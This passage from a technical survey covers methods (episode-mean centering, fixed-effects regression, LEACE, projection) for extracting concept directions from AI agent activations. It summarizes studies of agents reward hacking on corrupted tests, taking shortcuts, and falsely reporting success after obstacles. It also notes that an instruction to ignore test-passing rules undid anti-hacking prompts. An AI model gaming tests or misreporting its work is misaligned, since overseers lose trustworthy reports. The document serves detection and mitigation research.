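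Another experiment in the same post gave a clearer result. For tasks in which the model sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes didn't, Abdibayev froze runs at successive points and sampled new continuations. After the model's first command, both outcomes were still common. Once the model had seen the terminal's response and reacted to it, the outcome was much easier to predict. In one task, the model's first search for the program htop found nothing, but a broader search later found it. After the second result, the share of continuations that took a shortcut rose from 4 to 59 percent.

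To test whether the feedback caused the change, Abdibayev altered only the terminal output that followed the first command. Reversing what the output implied, for example by making a failure look like a success, shifted the rate of shortcuts by about 29 percent on average. Rewording the output without changing its facts shifted it by about 12 percent. Some of that 12 percent is probably chance, because two samples from the same prefix rarely give the same rate, and the post treats the rewording as having no effect. The reversed feedback also lowered the share of runs that passed the grader from about 85 to 59 percent. The files had not changed, so the model was acting on false information.

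These results complicate the choice of branchpoint. If the continuations branch before the first feedback, both outcomes are still possible, but the continuations will then read different terminal output, and subtracting the block's mean does not remove that difference. If they branch after the feedback, they all share that output, but many blocks will contain only one outcome. A researcher would have to look for the few states after the feedback from which both outcomes still occur.

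### Averaging contrasts within task types

A coarser unit is sometimes the only one available. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that meet an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, and either report it or pretend to have succeeded. They had 1,500 training runs of Qwen3-14B, half honest and half deceptive, from five types of task. Each run has a single label, so subtracting episode means would have removed the difference between honest and deceptive runs. They also sampled at temperature 0, so repeated runs of one task are nearly identical and seldom include both outcomes.

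Li, Guo and colleagues averaged each run's activations over the steps before its honest or deceptive behavior became visible. Within each task type, they subtracted the mean of the deceptive runs from the mean of the honest ones, then averaged the five differences with equal weights. The subtraction cancels anything that all runs of a type share. In the coding and booking example, the coordinate for code is constant within each type, so its contribution falls from 0.6 to zero. They give a different reason for the method: types with more runs would otherwise dominate the direction. Equal weights prevent this, but they also give a type with ten deceptive runs as much influence as one with two hundred, even though the average over ten runs is much noisier.

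Adding this direction to the activations of runs flagged by a detector raised the share of honest outcomes in the test set from 50.0 to 71.6 percent. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest did not stay honest. Li, Guo and colleagues did not steer with a pooled direction for comparison, so their result does not show that the balancing caused the improvement.

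Differences between tasks of the same type remain in the direction. If deception is easier when the missing file has a predictable format, the direction may partly represent file format. Averaging across types can also weaken the concept signal when deception takes a different form in each type. A component that occurs in only one of the five types keeps a fifth of its size, and components that point in opposite directions cancel. A type in which the agent always deceives has no honest runs to compare with, so it contributes nothing to the average.

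### Finding the units by clustering

All of this assumes the researcher knows which steps belong together. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm to find the groups. The paper studies probes that look for a model's knowledge without labels, using contrast pairs, which are two copies of the same text with opposite endings, such as a movie review followed once by "positive" and once by "negative". One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives the two halves of each pair confident and opposite scores. Truth has this property, but other features that are more prominent in the data may have it too.

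In their simplest test, they added one random word to half of the prompts and another word to the rest. Both halves of a pair contain the same word, so it should cancel. But if the model represents each combination of word and ending along a separate direction, the combination differs between the halves and can mislead the probe. Subtracting one mean for positive endings and one for negative endings helps if this is done separately for each group of prompts, but not if the means are taken over all prompts, because the combinations differ between the groups.

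To find the groups, Laurito and colleagues averaged the two activations of each pair and clustered the averages. One half of each pair is true and the other false, so truth should cancel in the average and not affect the clustering. On Mistral-7B, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 0.53 to 0.77. The accuracy of a related method based on principal components, the directions along which data vary most, rose from 0.51 to 0.81, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.94. When the distraction was the opinion of a fictional expert, contrast-consistent search improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the principal-component method improved only from 0.68 to 0.69.

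The gain did not carry over to a later test. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school math problems and added a professor's opinion that favored one solution at random. Normalizing by cluster was not appreciably better than normalizing the whole dataset at once, possibly because the professor names a different number in each prompt, so the pairs may not fall into clear groups as they did with two repeated words. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) still uses the basic idea, subtracting cluster means from activations before measuring the angles between concepts.

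Clustering would remove the concept if the answer could be inferred from the pair averages. Enthusiastic reviews, for instance, might form a cluster. Every "positive" ending in it would be true and every "negative" one false, so subtracting the two means would remove the average effect of truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no such information. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar situation by training unsupervised probes on only correct or only incorrect solutions. The probes did much worse when trained on only correct solutions, as this reasoning predicts, but training on only incorrect ones worked as well as training on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

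Agent steps do not come in contrast pairs, so they lack this safeguard. If cheating strongly affects the activations, clustering the raw steps could group the cheating steps together, and subtracting the cluster means would then remove the cheating signal too.

### Projecting out components of neutral text

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues published emotion vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote stories about characters feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, then averaged over all stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because each emotion has the same number of stories on each topic, the topics' average effects cancel.

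The emotion vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found enough principal components to explain half of the variance. They then subtracted each emotion vector's projection onto these components. If the columns of U are the components, a vector v becomes v − UUᵀv. This step made the readings less erratic from token to token, but the main findings held without it. They expected some confounds from the dataset to remain.

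In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), for example, the emotion vectors responded most strongly on ordinary text to citations and to contractions such as "don't" and "didn't". The highest readings of sixteen fear-related vectors fell on only 72 distinct places in the text, out of a possible 320.

Evidence that the projection helps is mixed. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) applied it using 250 neutral stories, and the correct emotion then ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 for guessing. This shows that the vectors work, but it compares them with chance, not with the same vectors before projection. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) separately tested the parts of a method that subtracts an overall mean and projects activations using other, unwanted concepts. Combining the two steered best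 on all three models, and five to ten unwanted concepts provided most of the benefit.

Projection can delete a concept that mean subtraction would preserve. Subtracting an episode's mean moves all its activations by the same amount, so the differences between its steps don't change. Projection removes every difference along the chosen directions, including those between a cheating step and an honest one in the same episode. For example, if neutral transcripts vary in how tense they are, one of their components may represent tension, and removing it would weaken the vectors for calm and nervous. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) deliberately removed a component that it had linked to carrying out the desired behavior, and steering became consistently weaker.

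For agents, the neutral text might be steps from runs without cheating. But honest runs also differ in how carefully the agent checks its work, and that difference may well be part of what separates cheating from honesty. A researcher can measure the overlap by computing how much of the vector's squared length the projection removes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing 100 components removes about 2.4 percent of a random vector's squared length. A much larger loss is a reason to repeat the analysis with the original vector, as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

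| Unit | Confound removed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Differences between types | Both labels within each type |
| Task | Differences between types and between tasks | Both labels within each task, usually from repeated runs |
| Episode | Everything constant during a run, including its task | Labels for single steps, with both labels in the same run |
| Shared starting point | Everything before the branchpoint | Many continuations from each branchpoint, with both outcomes |
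| Cluster of contrast pairs | Prominent features shared by a cluster | Pairs with opposite endings, but no labels or known groups |
| None (projection) | Main directions of variation in neutral text | Similar text without the concept |

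## Subtracting the episode mean and extracting the direction

Once individual steps have labels and some episodes contain steps with each label, a researcher can use the episode as the unit and extract the direction with a few lines of arithmetic. Several variants of this calculation look alike but give different results. Some get the direction right but its length wrong, and a common one subtracts a mean that does not remove the confound.

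### Where the bias comes from

In the model of one activation, leave out position and noise, so that h_it = a_i + c_it v, and let every episode have T steps. Episode i supplies Tp_i positive steps with the activation a_i + v and T(1 − p_i) negative steps with the activation a_i. Pooling the positives therefore gives the most weight to the shifts of episodes with many positives, and pooling the negatives does the opposite:

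mean of the positives = v + E[a_i p_i] / p

mean of the negatives = E[a_i(1 − p_i)] / (1 − p)

E stands for the average over episodes and p for the overall share of positives. The difference between these means is v plus a fraction with the denominator p(1 − p). The numerator is (1 − p)E[a_i p_i] − p(E[a_i] − E[a_i p_i]), which simplifies to E[a_i p_i] − pE[a_i]. That is the covariance of a_i and p_i, so the pooled difference in means is

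v + Cov(a_i, p_i) / (p(1 − p))

Economists call the second term omitted variable bias. *Causal Panel Designs* uses this name for the error from leaving a person's background out of the schooling regression. The formula still holds when episodes differ in length, as long as each episode is weighted by its number of steps.

Rare concepts are more vulnerable to this bias because they make its denominator smaller. Along any one coordinate, the bias equals r · s · √b / √(p(1 − p)), where r is the correlation between the shifts and the p_i, s is the standard deviation of the shifts, and b is the share of the label's variance that lies between episodes. With r, s and b fixed, the bias is more than twice as large when 5 percent of steps are positive as when half are.

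### Two episodes

In a simple example, two episodes have ten steps each and activations have only two coordinates. Episode A has eight positive steps and a shift of (4, 0). Episode B has two positive steps and a shift of (0, 0). The concept direction v is (0, 1), so the concept does not affect the first coordinate.

| Episode | Positive steps | Negative steps | Episode mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 at (4, 1) | 2 at (4, 0) | (4, 0.8) |
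| B | 2 at (0, 1) | 8 at (0, 0) | (0, 0.2) |

Over both episodes, the positives average (3.2, 1) and the negatives (0.8, 0). The pooled difference is (2.4, 1), and its cosine with v is 0.38, so the extracted direction is 67 degrees away from the concept. The formula gives the same value for the first coordinate, because the covariance there is 0.6, and 0.6 divided by 0.25 is 2.4.

Subtracting each episode's mean from its steps moves the positives of A to (0, 0.2) and its negatives to (0, −0.8), and moves the positives of B to (0, 0.8) and its negatives to (0, −0.2). The first coordinate is now zero everywhere, because a shift present at every step of an episode is also present in its mean. Within each episode, the positives still exceed the negatives by (0, 1).

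Pooling the centered activations and taking the difference in means again gives (0, 0.64), since the positives average 0.32 on the second coordinate and the negatives average −0.32. This vector points in the right direction but has lost more than a third of its length, because an episode's mean is a_i + p_i v, and subtracting it also removes p_i times the concept. Episode A supplies most of the positives, and each of them loses 0.8 of v.

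In general, the length shrinks to the average of p_i(1 − p_i) divided by p(1 − p), which is the within-episode share of the label's variance. Centering the labels as well corrects this. A label of 1 becomes 0.2 in episode A and 0.8 in episode B, and a label of 0 becomes −0.8 and −0.2. These equal the centered values of the second coordinate, so regressing one on the other gives a slope of 1.

The shrinkage is harmless if the researcher scales the direction to length 1 or compares layers using the same labels. It matters when the researcher interprets the length, for instance to claim that a model represents cheating more strongly than sabotage. The two labels may cluster by episode to different degrees, which would shrink their directions by different factors.

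Suppose a third ten-step episode, C, has no positives and the shift (0, 5). Its steps join the pooled negatives, whose average becomes (0.4, 2.5). The pooled difference becomes (2.8, −1.5), which points against the concept, with a cosine of −0.47. Subtracting the episode mean moves every step of C to zero. If the labels are centered too, C adds nothing to the estimate, which stays at (0, 1). If they aren't, C's zeros still pull the average of the negatives toward zero, and the estimate's length falls from 0.64 to 0.48.

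### One intercept per episode

An economist would remove the shifts by regression. For each coordinate of the activation, the regression is

h_it = α_i + c_it β + error

with a separate intercept α_i for every episode. These intercepts are the fixed effects. *fixest* (2026), a paper on a software package for such regressions in the language R, describes the notation as shorthand for a set of indicator variables, one for each unit. With 300 episodes, the regression has 300 extra columns.

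Least squares chooses the intercepts and β to minimize the sum of squared errors. For any given β, the best intercept for an episode is the one that makes its errors average zero. That is h̄_i − p_i β, where h̄_i is the episode's mean activation. Substituting it turns the error at step t into

(h_it − h̄_i) − (c_it − p_i)β

This is the error from regressing centered activations on centered labels without intercepts. The same β minimizes both sums, so the two methods give identical slopes.

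The result is a special case of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states it, a variable's coefficient in a long regression stays the same if the analyst first regresses that variable on all the others and keeps only the residual. When the other variables are episode indicators, the residual is the variable's deviation from its episode mean. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that statisticians have known the result since Yule's work of 1907, and that it is pure linear algebra with no assumption about how the data arose. The two calculations therefore agree even when the model of one activation is badly wrong.

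The theorem also explains why the direction came out shorter. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), residualizing the explanatory variable is crucial, while residualizing the outcome is optional. In a difference in means, the label is the explanatory variable and the activation is the outcome. In the example, centering only the activations gave (0, 0.64), while centering only the labels would have given (0, 1).

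Researchers in finance often made this mistake by subtracting an industry's average from each firm's outcome and leaving the explanatory variables alone. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Common Errors*, showed that this gives inconsistent estimates, meaning they stay wrong however much data there is. Adding the group's mean outcome as a control variable does not fix the problem. Centering only the activations makes just the direction's length wrong when a single binary label is the only explanatory variable. It can also tilt the direction when there is a second explanatory variable whose mean differs between episodes, such as the step number in runs of unequal length.

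For a linear probe fitted by least squares, the roles are reversed. The activations are now the explanatory variables and the label is the outcome, so centering the activations is enough. The same half-finished centering that shortens a difference in means gives such a probe exactly the weights it would have with an intercept for every episode. (A logistic probe has no such shortcut.)

Subtracting the first step's activation in an agent run would cancel a_i as well as subtracting the mean does. The econometrics paper *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (Kaddoura, 2026) uses both methods to remove each unit's fixed effect, subtracting the unit's first observation in one stage and its mean in another. But with the first method, anything peculiar to the first step would enter every difference, whereas a mean over fifty steps averages most of it out.

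### How much each episode counts

Let d_i be the difference in means within episode i. The simplest estimate averages the d_i over all episodes that contain both labels, with equal weights. The fixed-effects regression also averages them, but it gives episode i the weight

T_i p_i(1 − p_i)

where T_i is the number of steps in the episode. Pooling the centered activations and taking their difference in means uses the same weights, so its direction is always that of the regression.

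If the noise is independent between steps and has the same variance at every step, the variance of d_i is proportional to 1 / (T_i p_i(1 − p_i)). The regression therefore weights each episode in inverse proportion to this variance, which gives the least noisy estimate when v is the same in every episode. When the concept is rare, 1 − p_i is close to 1, so the weight is roughly the number of positive steps, T_i p_i. A run in which the agent cheats twenty times then counts almost twenty times as much as a run in which it cheats once.

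In the example, episodes A and B both have the weight 1.6, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8, so the two averages agree. In general, they give systematically different directions only if the weights vary and the d_i vary with them. Suppose that an agent cheats in 25 of 50 steps in one episode, where the concept moves the activation by (0, 1), and in only one of 50 steps in another, where it moves it by (1, 0). Equal weights give (0.5, 0.5). The regression weights are 12.5 and 0.98, which give about (0.07, 0.93), so the episode with a single act of cheating has little effect on the result.

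In *Broken or Fixed Effects?*, Gibbons, Suárez Serrato and Urbancic (2014) measured how much this can matter by reanalyzing eight influential papers from the *American Economic Review*. In one of them, researchers had offered microloans to South Africans at random interest rates and estimated how strongly the rate affected borrowing. The estimated effect was −32.4 for low-risk borrowers and −2.7 for high-risk borrowers. High-risk borrowers made up 78 percent of the sample but received 90 percent of the regression's weight, because the researchers had varied their rates the most. The fixed-effects estimate was −4.4, while weighting each risk group by its share of the sample gave −7.0. In five of the eight papers, the fixed-effects estimate differed from the average effect at the 5 percent significance level.

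Gibbons and colleagues recommend estimating a slope for each group and averaging the slopes, weighted by group size. For agents, this would weight each d_i by the episode's length. Their theory assumes a fixed number of groups that each grow large, whereas agent data usually have many episodes with few positive steps. Equal weights give an episode with one positive step as much influence as any other, even though its d_i is very noisy and one wrong label can spoil it.

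A researcher who believes that all runs share a common v should use the regression weights, while one who wants the average over runs should use equal weights and accept more noise. Computing both directions takes little compute, and if the cosine between them is near 1, the choice makes little difference. Neither method can include runs with only one label, so the average covers only runs in which the concept is present at some points and absent at others.

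### Centering as erasure

Centering also removes the episode's identity from the activations in a precise sense. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for erasing a chosen concept from a representation. Its central theorem is that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at predicting a class if and only if all classes have the same mean. If each episode is a class, centering meets this condition exactly, because every episode's mean becomes zero. A linear probe then cannot tell on the training data which episode a step came from. (The theorem also covers the fall to chance that Sahoo and colleagues observed, where each type of reasoning had a benchmark to itself.)

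A follow-up post, EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, assumes the class of every data point is known and derives the edit that hides the class from linear classifiers with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. The edit regresses the activations on the class, keeps the residuals and adds back the overall mean. With episodes as classes, the result is h_it − h̄_i + h̄, where h̄ is the mean of all steps. This is ordinary centering followed by adding the same vector to every step, which does not change the differences between steps.

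The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the two-episode example, the second coordinate after centering is 0.2 or −0.8 in episode A and 0.8 or −0.2 in episode B. All four values differ, so a lookup table can identify the episode every time. They differ because each episode's mean includes the term p_i v, and a nonlinear probe trained on the centered activations could use these differences to infer how common the concept was in the run. EleutherAI warns of this effect, reporting that in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the erased concept better than networks trained on the original data.

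Standard LEACE, by contrast, does not need to know the class of a new data point. It fits one fixed transformation that deletes the directions in which the class means differ, after adjusting for correlations between coordinates. With few classes, this removes little other information. Erasing 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT removed 17 dimensions, while an older method removed 360. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

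There are far more episodes than parts of speech. For the 300 web-agent runs of Aghzal and colleagues, LEACE would delete up to 299 of the 3,584 dimensions. Since the episode means contain p_i v, the deleted directions can overlap with the concept. If there are more episodes than dimensions, the episode means can differ in every direction, and LEACE would then map all activations to a single point. Centering avoids this because it shifts all activations in an episode by the same vector and deletes no dimensions.

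Subtracting one global mean moves all episodes by the same amount, so the differences between their means remain. A common recipe, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes as a substitute for matched examples, subtracts the mean of the full dataset from the mean activation of the samples that show a behavior. The full dataset includes the positives, so the result is only the pooled difference in means multiplied by 1 − p. In the two-episode example, it is (3.2, 1) − (2, 0.5) = (1.2, 0.5), half of (2.4, 1). The recipe removes what all activations have in common, as the paper intends, but the ordinary pooled difference already does that.

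### Hacking and declining in Qwen3.5-27B

Meek and colleagues (October 2026) gave every run equal weight in their within-run subtraction. Their coding tasks with corrupted tests come from the ImpossibleBench collection. The 103 runs have up to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens each, and 42 ended in a successful hack. The researchers used 24 of these 42 to fit the directions and eight to choose the layer and other settings. They put the tasks from the remaining ten in the test set.

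Another language model, GLM-5, labeled the sentences. Its hacking labels agreed reasonably well with human labels (an F1 of 0.784, where 1 is perfect). It also labeled sentences in which the agent explicitly declined to hack, usually by accepting that the tests would fail. Meek and colleagues computed a vector for declining the same way they computed the one for hacking, by comparing these sentences with the other reasoning sentences in the same run.

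The hacking and declining vectors have a cosine of 0.35, although the behaviors are opposites. The run's shift cannot explain this overlap, because each subtraction is done within one run and cancels the shift. Sentences of both kinds occur when the agent has decided how to end the task, typically late in its reasoning and just before a tool call. Meek and colleagues therefore scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted the declining vector from the hacking vector. The resulting direction, u, is perpendicular to the component that the two share.

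A cosine of 0.35 implies that the shared component makes up about two thirds of the hacking vector's squared length. The cosine between u and the hacking vector is only 0.57. So even after within-run subtraction, most of the "hacking" direction was also present in refusals to hack. Some of this shared component may still concern hacking, since an agent that declines a hack is also thinking about one. When Meek and colleagues used a method that translates directions into words, the shared component's top results included "fake" and "workaround", along with line breaks and an end-of-text marker.

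To test their explanation, they built a separate "approach-to-action" axis for how close the agent is to acting. They compared reasoning tokens 20 to 60 positions before the end of a turn with tokens more than 200 positions before it, again within each run. They left out every turn that contained a hacking or declining sentence or ended in the run's first hacking edit, so the axis could not pick up either behavior. They also balanced the two groups by how far into the turn the tokens came, since the axis might otherwise have measured only elapsed reasoning. On the eight validation runs, the axis separated late from early tokens with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a probe given only the token's position in the turn.

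The axis has a cosine of 0.63 with the shared component, which supports the explanation. It also has a cosine of −0.24 with u, so contrasting hacking with declining did not entirely remove the axis from u. Declining sentences are more closely tied to finishing than hacking sentences, partly because the labeling instructions define declining largely as a commitment to submit an honest result. Moving an activation away from hacking along u therefore also moves it somewhat toward wrapping up.

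Meek and colleagues then used u to change the agent's behavior. Their main method, activation capping, measures the projection of each reasoning token's activation onto u at layer 35. If the projection exceeds a threshold, the method subtracts just enough of u to bring it down to the threshold. They chose capping partly because the highest projection in a stretch of reasoning predicted a coming hack better than the average did. For comparison, they added a fixed multiple of a direction to every reasoning token's activation.

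They tested each setting on 30 tasks with two runs per task, and measured the agent's ability on the original, solvable versions:

| Intervention | Hacked | Honest submission | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap u at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap u at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap u at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap u at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap u at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
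| Add −4 times u | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Add 16 times an optimized vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Instructions against hacking | 2% | 78% | 77% |

With 60 runs per setting, the 90 percent interval for the unsteered hacking rate is 18 to 37 percent, and the interval for an observed rate of zero is 0 to 4 percent. Steering did reduce hacking, but there are too few runs to rank the stronger settings. Written instructions worked as well as steering until Meek and colleagues added a sentence to the task telling the agent to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests. That sentence undid most of the improvement from the instructions.

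The direction also had some effect outside coding. On writing tasks with exploitable grading rules, adding a negative multiple of u lowered the hacking rate from 42 to 28 percent. In short stories where the main character has to answer an awkward question, steering toward hacking generally produced more lies. In a story about a broken stereo, for example, the share of lies rose from 45 to 90 percent. Steering away from hacking had a weaker and less consistent effect, and in a story about an inflated résumé, the share of lies rose from 70 to 90 percent.

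### Steering and the meaning of a direction

These experiments show that changing activations along u changes how often the agent hacks, but not that centering by run improved the direction. Meek and colleagues could have computed a direction from pooled sentences with the same labels and capped it in the same way, but neither the main results nor the appendices include one. The optimized vector gives more reason for doubt, because it reduced hacking at least as well as u did, and they found it without averaging activations or subtracting a run's mean. They adjusted a random vector until the model favored sentences in which the agent declines to hack over sentences in which it commits to a hack.

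The result also doesn't show that u represents only hacking. If −u also encourages the agent to finish, some of the reduction in hacking could come from the agent giving up sooner. The table provides limited evidence against this. An agent that gave up would probably solve fewer of the original tasks, but the solve rate under capping stayed between 72 and 77 percent. The share of runs on impossible tasks that ended in neither a hack nor an honest submission rose from 13 percent to between 15 and 25 percent, so there is no sign in the totals that the agent became more inclined to finish.

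Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, also give a general reason for caution, arguing that steering cannot single out one direction. To a first approximation, a matrix maps a small change in an activation to a change in the output, so adding a vector that this matrix maps to zero does not change a steering vector's effect. If the contamination k in a pooled direction v + k were such a vector, v + k would steer as well as v.

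Their experiments support a weaker claim, that adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changes the model's outputs but has little effect on the measured trait. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they steered for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added these random vectors. The traits, as measured by classifiers, changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. In a separate test on Qwen, adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector shifted the model's scores for the next token 85 to 105 percent as far as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that two extraction methods gave vectors with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but similar effects. Very different directions may steer equally well, or some of these vectors may have barely changed the trait.

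Even if only the weaker claim holds, a drop in hacking is poor evidence of what a direction from agent runs represents. Contamination from the run could change the agent's tone or choice of tools without changing the hacking rate, and a test that counts only hacks would miss it.

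## When centering removes the concept itself

*Parallel Worlds*, a textbook chapter on panel data, warns that centering typically removes "both good and bad variation". In agent data, centering removes the concept signal completely when every run either has the concept throughout or lacks it throughout. When the concept varies a little within runs, centering removes only part of the signal, and a researcher can easily mistake that loss for the removal of a confound.

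### Concepts that last the whole run

Suppose a system prompt tells the agent to act as a ruthless salesman in some runs and as a helpful clerk in others, and a researcher wants to find the direction v for the salesman. The label is 1 at every step of a salesman run, so the run's mean activation contains all of v, and subtracting the mean removes v from every step. Centering also sets every label to zero, so the regression has nothing to fit. More runs of the same kind would not help. The same is true of a goal or a secret instruction that holds for the whole run.

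Researchers often build persona directions from this kind of data. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 character traits, with pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage each one. A trait's vector is the mean activation over responses under the encouraging prompts minus the mean over responses under the discouraging prompts. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses the same method. Subtracting each response's mean activation first would make all of these vectors zero.

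Centering on a coarser unit can avoid this. The researcher can put the same questions to the model under both prompts and subtract each question's mean, which removes the question's subject and keeps the persona. The subtraction also keeps every other difference between the two prompts, such as length and vocabulary, so the researcher should vary the prompts' wording.

Another option is to create variation under a fixed prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had three language models answer about 100 questions for each of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, once in the persona and once as the ordinary assistant. All the false answers came with a persona prompt and all the true ones with the assistant's prompt, so the prompt alone predicted whether an answer was true. The paper then put both answers under the persona's prompt, as if the model had written both there. Many of the eight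 existing probes it tested failed on these pairs.

This gives a direction for falsehood with the persona held constant, not a direction for the persona. It also creates a new confound, because a flat-earther is unlikely to give a true answer, and giving one disobeys the prompt. The researchers built separate tests for likelihood and compliance, and every existing probe failed at least one of their three confounder tests.

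### Losing the level

When the concept is present at some steps of a run and absent at others, centering subtracts p_i v from every step, as it did in episodes A and B. Positive and negative steps still differ by v, so centering preserves the concept's direction but not its level.

If an agent cheats in nine of ten steps in one run and one of ten in another, centering leaves each cheating step with 0.1v in the first run and 0.9v in the second. A detector with its threshold at half the length of v would catch the one cheating step in the second run but miss all nine in the first. If the agent cheated at every step, centering would remove v entirely, and the run would look the same as one with no cheating.

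A researcher can restore the level by fitting the direction v to centered activations and then using it to score the original ones. These scores also include the projection of the episode's shift a_i onto v, so they are comparable across runs only if the shifts vary little along v.

The variation left after centering may also not be the kind the researcher wanted to study. *Panel data models and transitory fluctuations in the explanatory variable* (2008) argues that fixed-effects models often understate effects because changes within a unit tend to be short-lived and have little influence on behavior. Similarly, an agent might intend to deceive a user throughout a run, while the labels mark only the sentences that contain a lie. The within-run direction would then represent telling the lie more than intending to deceive.

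### How centering magnifies label noise

Labels contain errors, whether they come from people or from a language model acting as judge. In a regression of activations on labels, errors in the labels pull the slope toward zero. Griliches and Hausman (1986), in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, showed that centering can make this worse. In their basic model, the observed value is the true value plus an independent error. If there is no confound, the slope keeps a fraction of its true size equal to

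true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose a judge rates how deceptive each step is. The true ratings have a variance of 0.16 between episodes and 0.04 within them, and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.04. Before centering, the slope of a regression on the judge's ratings is 0.20/0.24, or 83 percent, of its true value. Centering removes the 0.16 but almost none of the error variance, because independent errors nearly cancel in the mean of a long episode. The slope is then 0.04/0.08, or 50 percent, of its true value.

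The slope has fallen by two fifths without any confound. In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) measured how often such a fall could mislead researchers who compare siblings to control for what families share. They simulated data with a real effect and no family confounding. When error made up 30 percent of the variance in measured exposure and siblings' measured exposures had a correlation of 0.4, about 90 percent of samples of 2,000 sibling pairs still showed a significant sign of family confounding (p < 0.05).

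Errors of this kind multiply every coordinate of a concept direction by the same fraction, so they shorten the vector without turning it. But the shorter vector is harder to distinguish from sampling noise, and the estimated direction becomes less stable.

Errors in 0/1 labels are not independent of the true label. They are always negatively correlated with it, because a true 1 can only be misread as 0 and a true 0 only as 1. Freeman (1983), in *Longitudinal Analyses of the Effects of Trade Unions*, worked out the consequences for union membership. In his example, 25 of 100 workers belong to a union and earn 30 percent more than the rest, but the survey misclassifies two members and two nonmembers. Comparing workers in one year then gives a difference of 27 percent, which is 10 percent too small.

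Freeman then supposed that 20 workers change status between two years. The survey shows 24 changes, of which only 18 are real. Comparing each worker across the two years gives a difference of 21 percent, 30 percent too small. Four errors that matter little among 100 workers have a large effect when the comparison relies on the few who appear to change.

Rare concepts in long runs are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of honest steps, about 64 percent of fifty-step runs without any cheating will contain at least one flagged step. These runs appear to contain both honest and cheating steps, so they enter the centered analysis, even though all the variation in their labels comes from the judge's errors.

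Centering can also help with label errors. A judge that misunderstands a task may rate every step of an episode too harshly, and subtracting the episode's mean rating removes that error. Whether centering helps overall depends on whether the errors cluster by episode more than the concept does.

A simple check is to have two judges label the same steps. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their labels estimates the fraction of the slope that survives. In the deception-rating example, the correlation would be 0.83 before centering and 0.50 after.

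With one judge, a researcher can compare the centered slope with the slope from differences between neighboring steps. Differencing removes more of the signal than centering does, because neighboring true ratings are usually similar. If their within-episode correlation is 0.5, the slope from differences shrinks to 33 percent of its size. Griliches and Hausman give formulas that recover the true slope and the error variance from the two estimates. The formulas require errors that are independent from step to step, which is doubtful for a judge that reads the whole transcript at once.

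### Why a probe weakens after centering

*Parallel Worlds* reproduces Freeman's later estimates of how much union membership raises wages. In three of four American surveys, the estimate fell when workers were compared with themselves over time instead of with each other, in one case from 0.19 to 0.09 in log wages. In the fourth, it rose from 0.14 to 0.16. Unions may recruit workers who would earn more anyway, in which case the lower estimates are more accurate. Freeman attributed much of the gap to errors in recording who had changed union status, and suggested that the truth probably lies between the two estimates. His argument depends on knowing the direction of the bias, which we rarely do for a coordinate of an activation.

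A probe may weaken after centering because it relied on a run-level confound that centering removed. The concept may also have varied mainly between runs, in which case centering removed the signal itself. Or the signal may still be there, but with too few mixed runs or too many label errors for the probe to detect it. Four tests help to separate these explanations.

The simplest check is to compute the within-episode share of the label's variance. If the share is 2 percent, the centered analysis uses almost none of the original variation, so we can infer little about confounding from a weak result. A large share makes it unlikely that centering removed the signal. However, label errors inflate the share. In the deception ratings example, they raise it from a true value of 20 percent to an observed 33 percent.

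The researcher can also fit one direction within episodes and another to the episode means. Regressing the episodes' mean activations on their shares of positive steps gives the between-episode direction

v + Cov(a_i, p_i) / Var(p_i)

In the earlier example, episodes A and B have means (4, 0.8) and (0, 0.2) and shares 0.8 and 0.2. The between-episode direction is therefore (6.67, 1), while the within-episode direction is (0, 1). The pooled direction is their average, weighted by the fractions of the label's variance within episodes (0.64) and between episodes (0.36): 0.64 × (0, 1) + 0.36 × (6.67, 1) = (2.4, 1).

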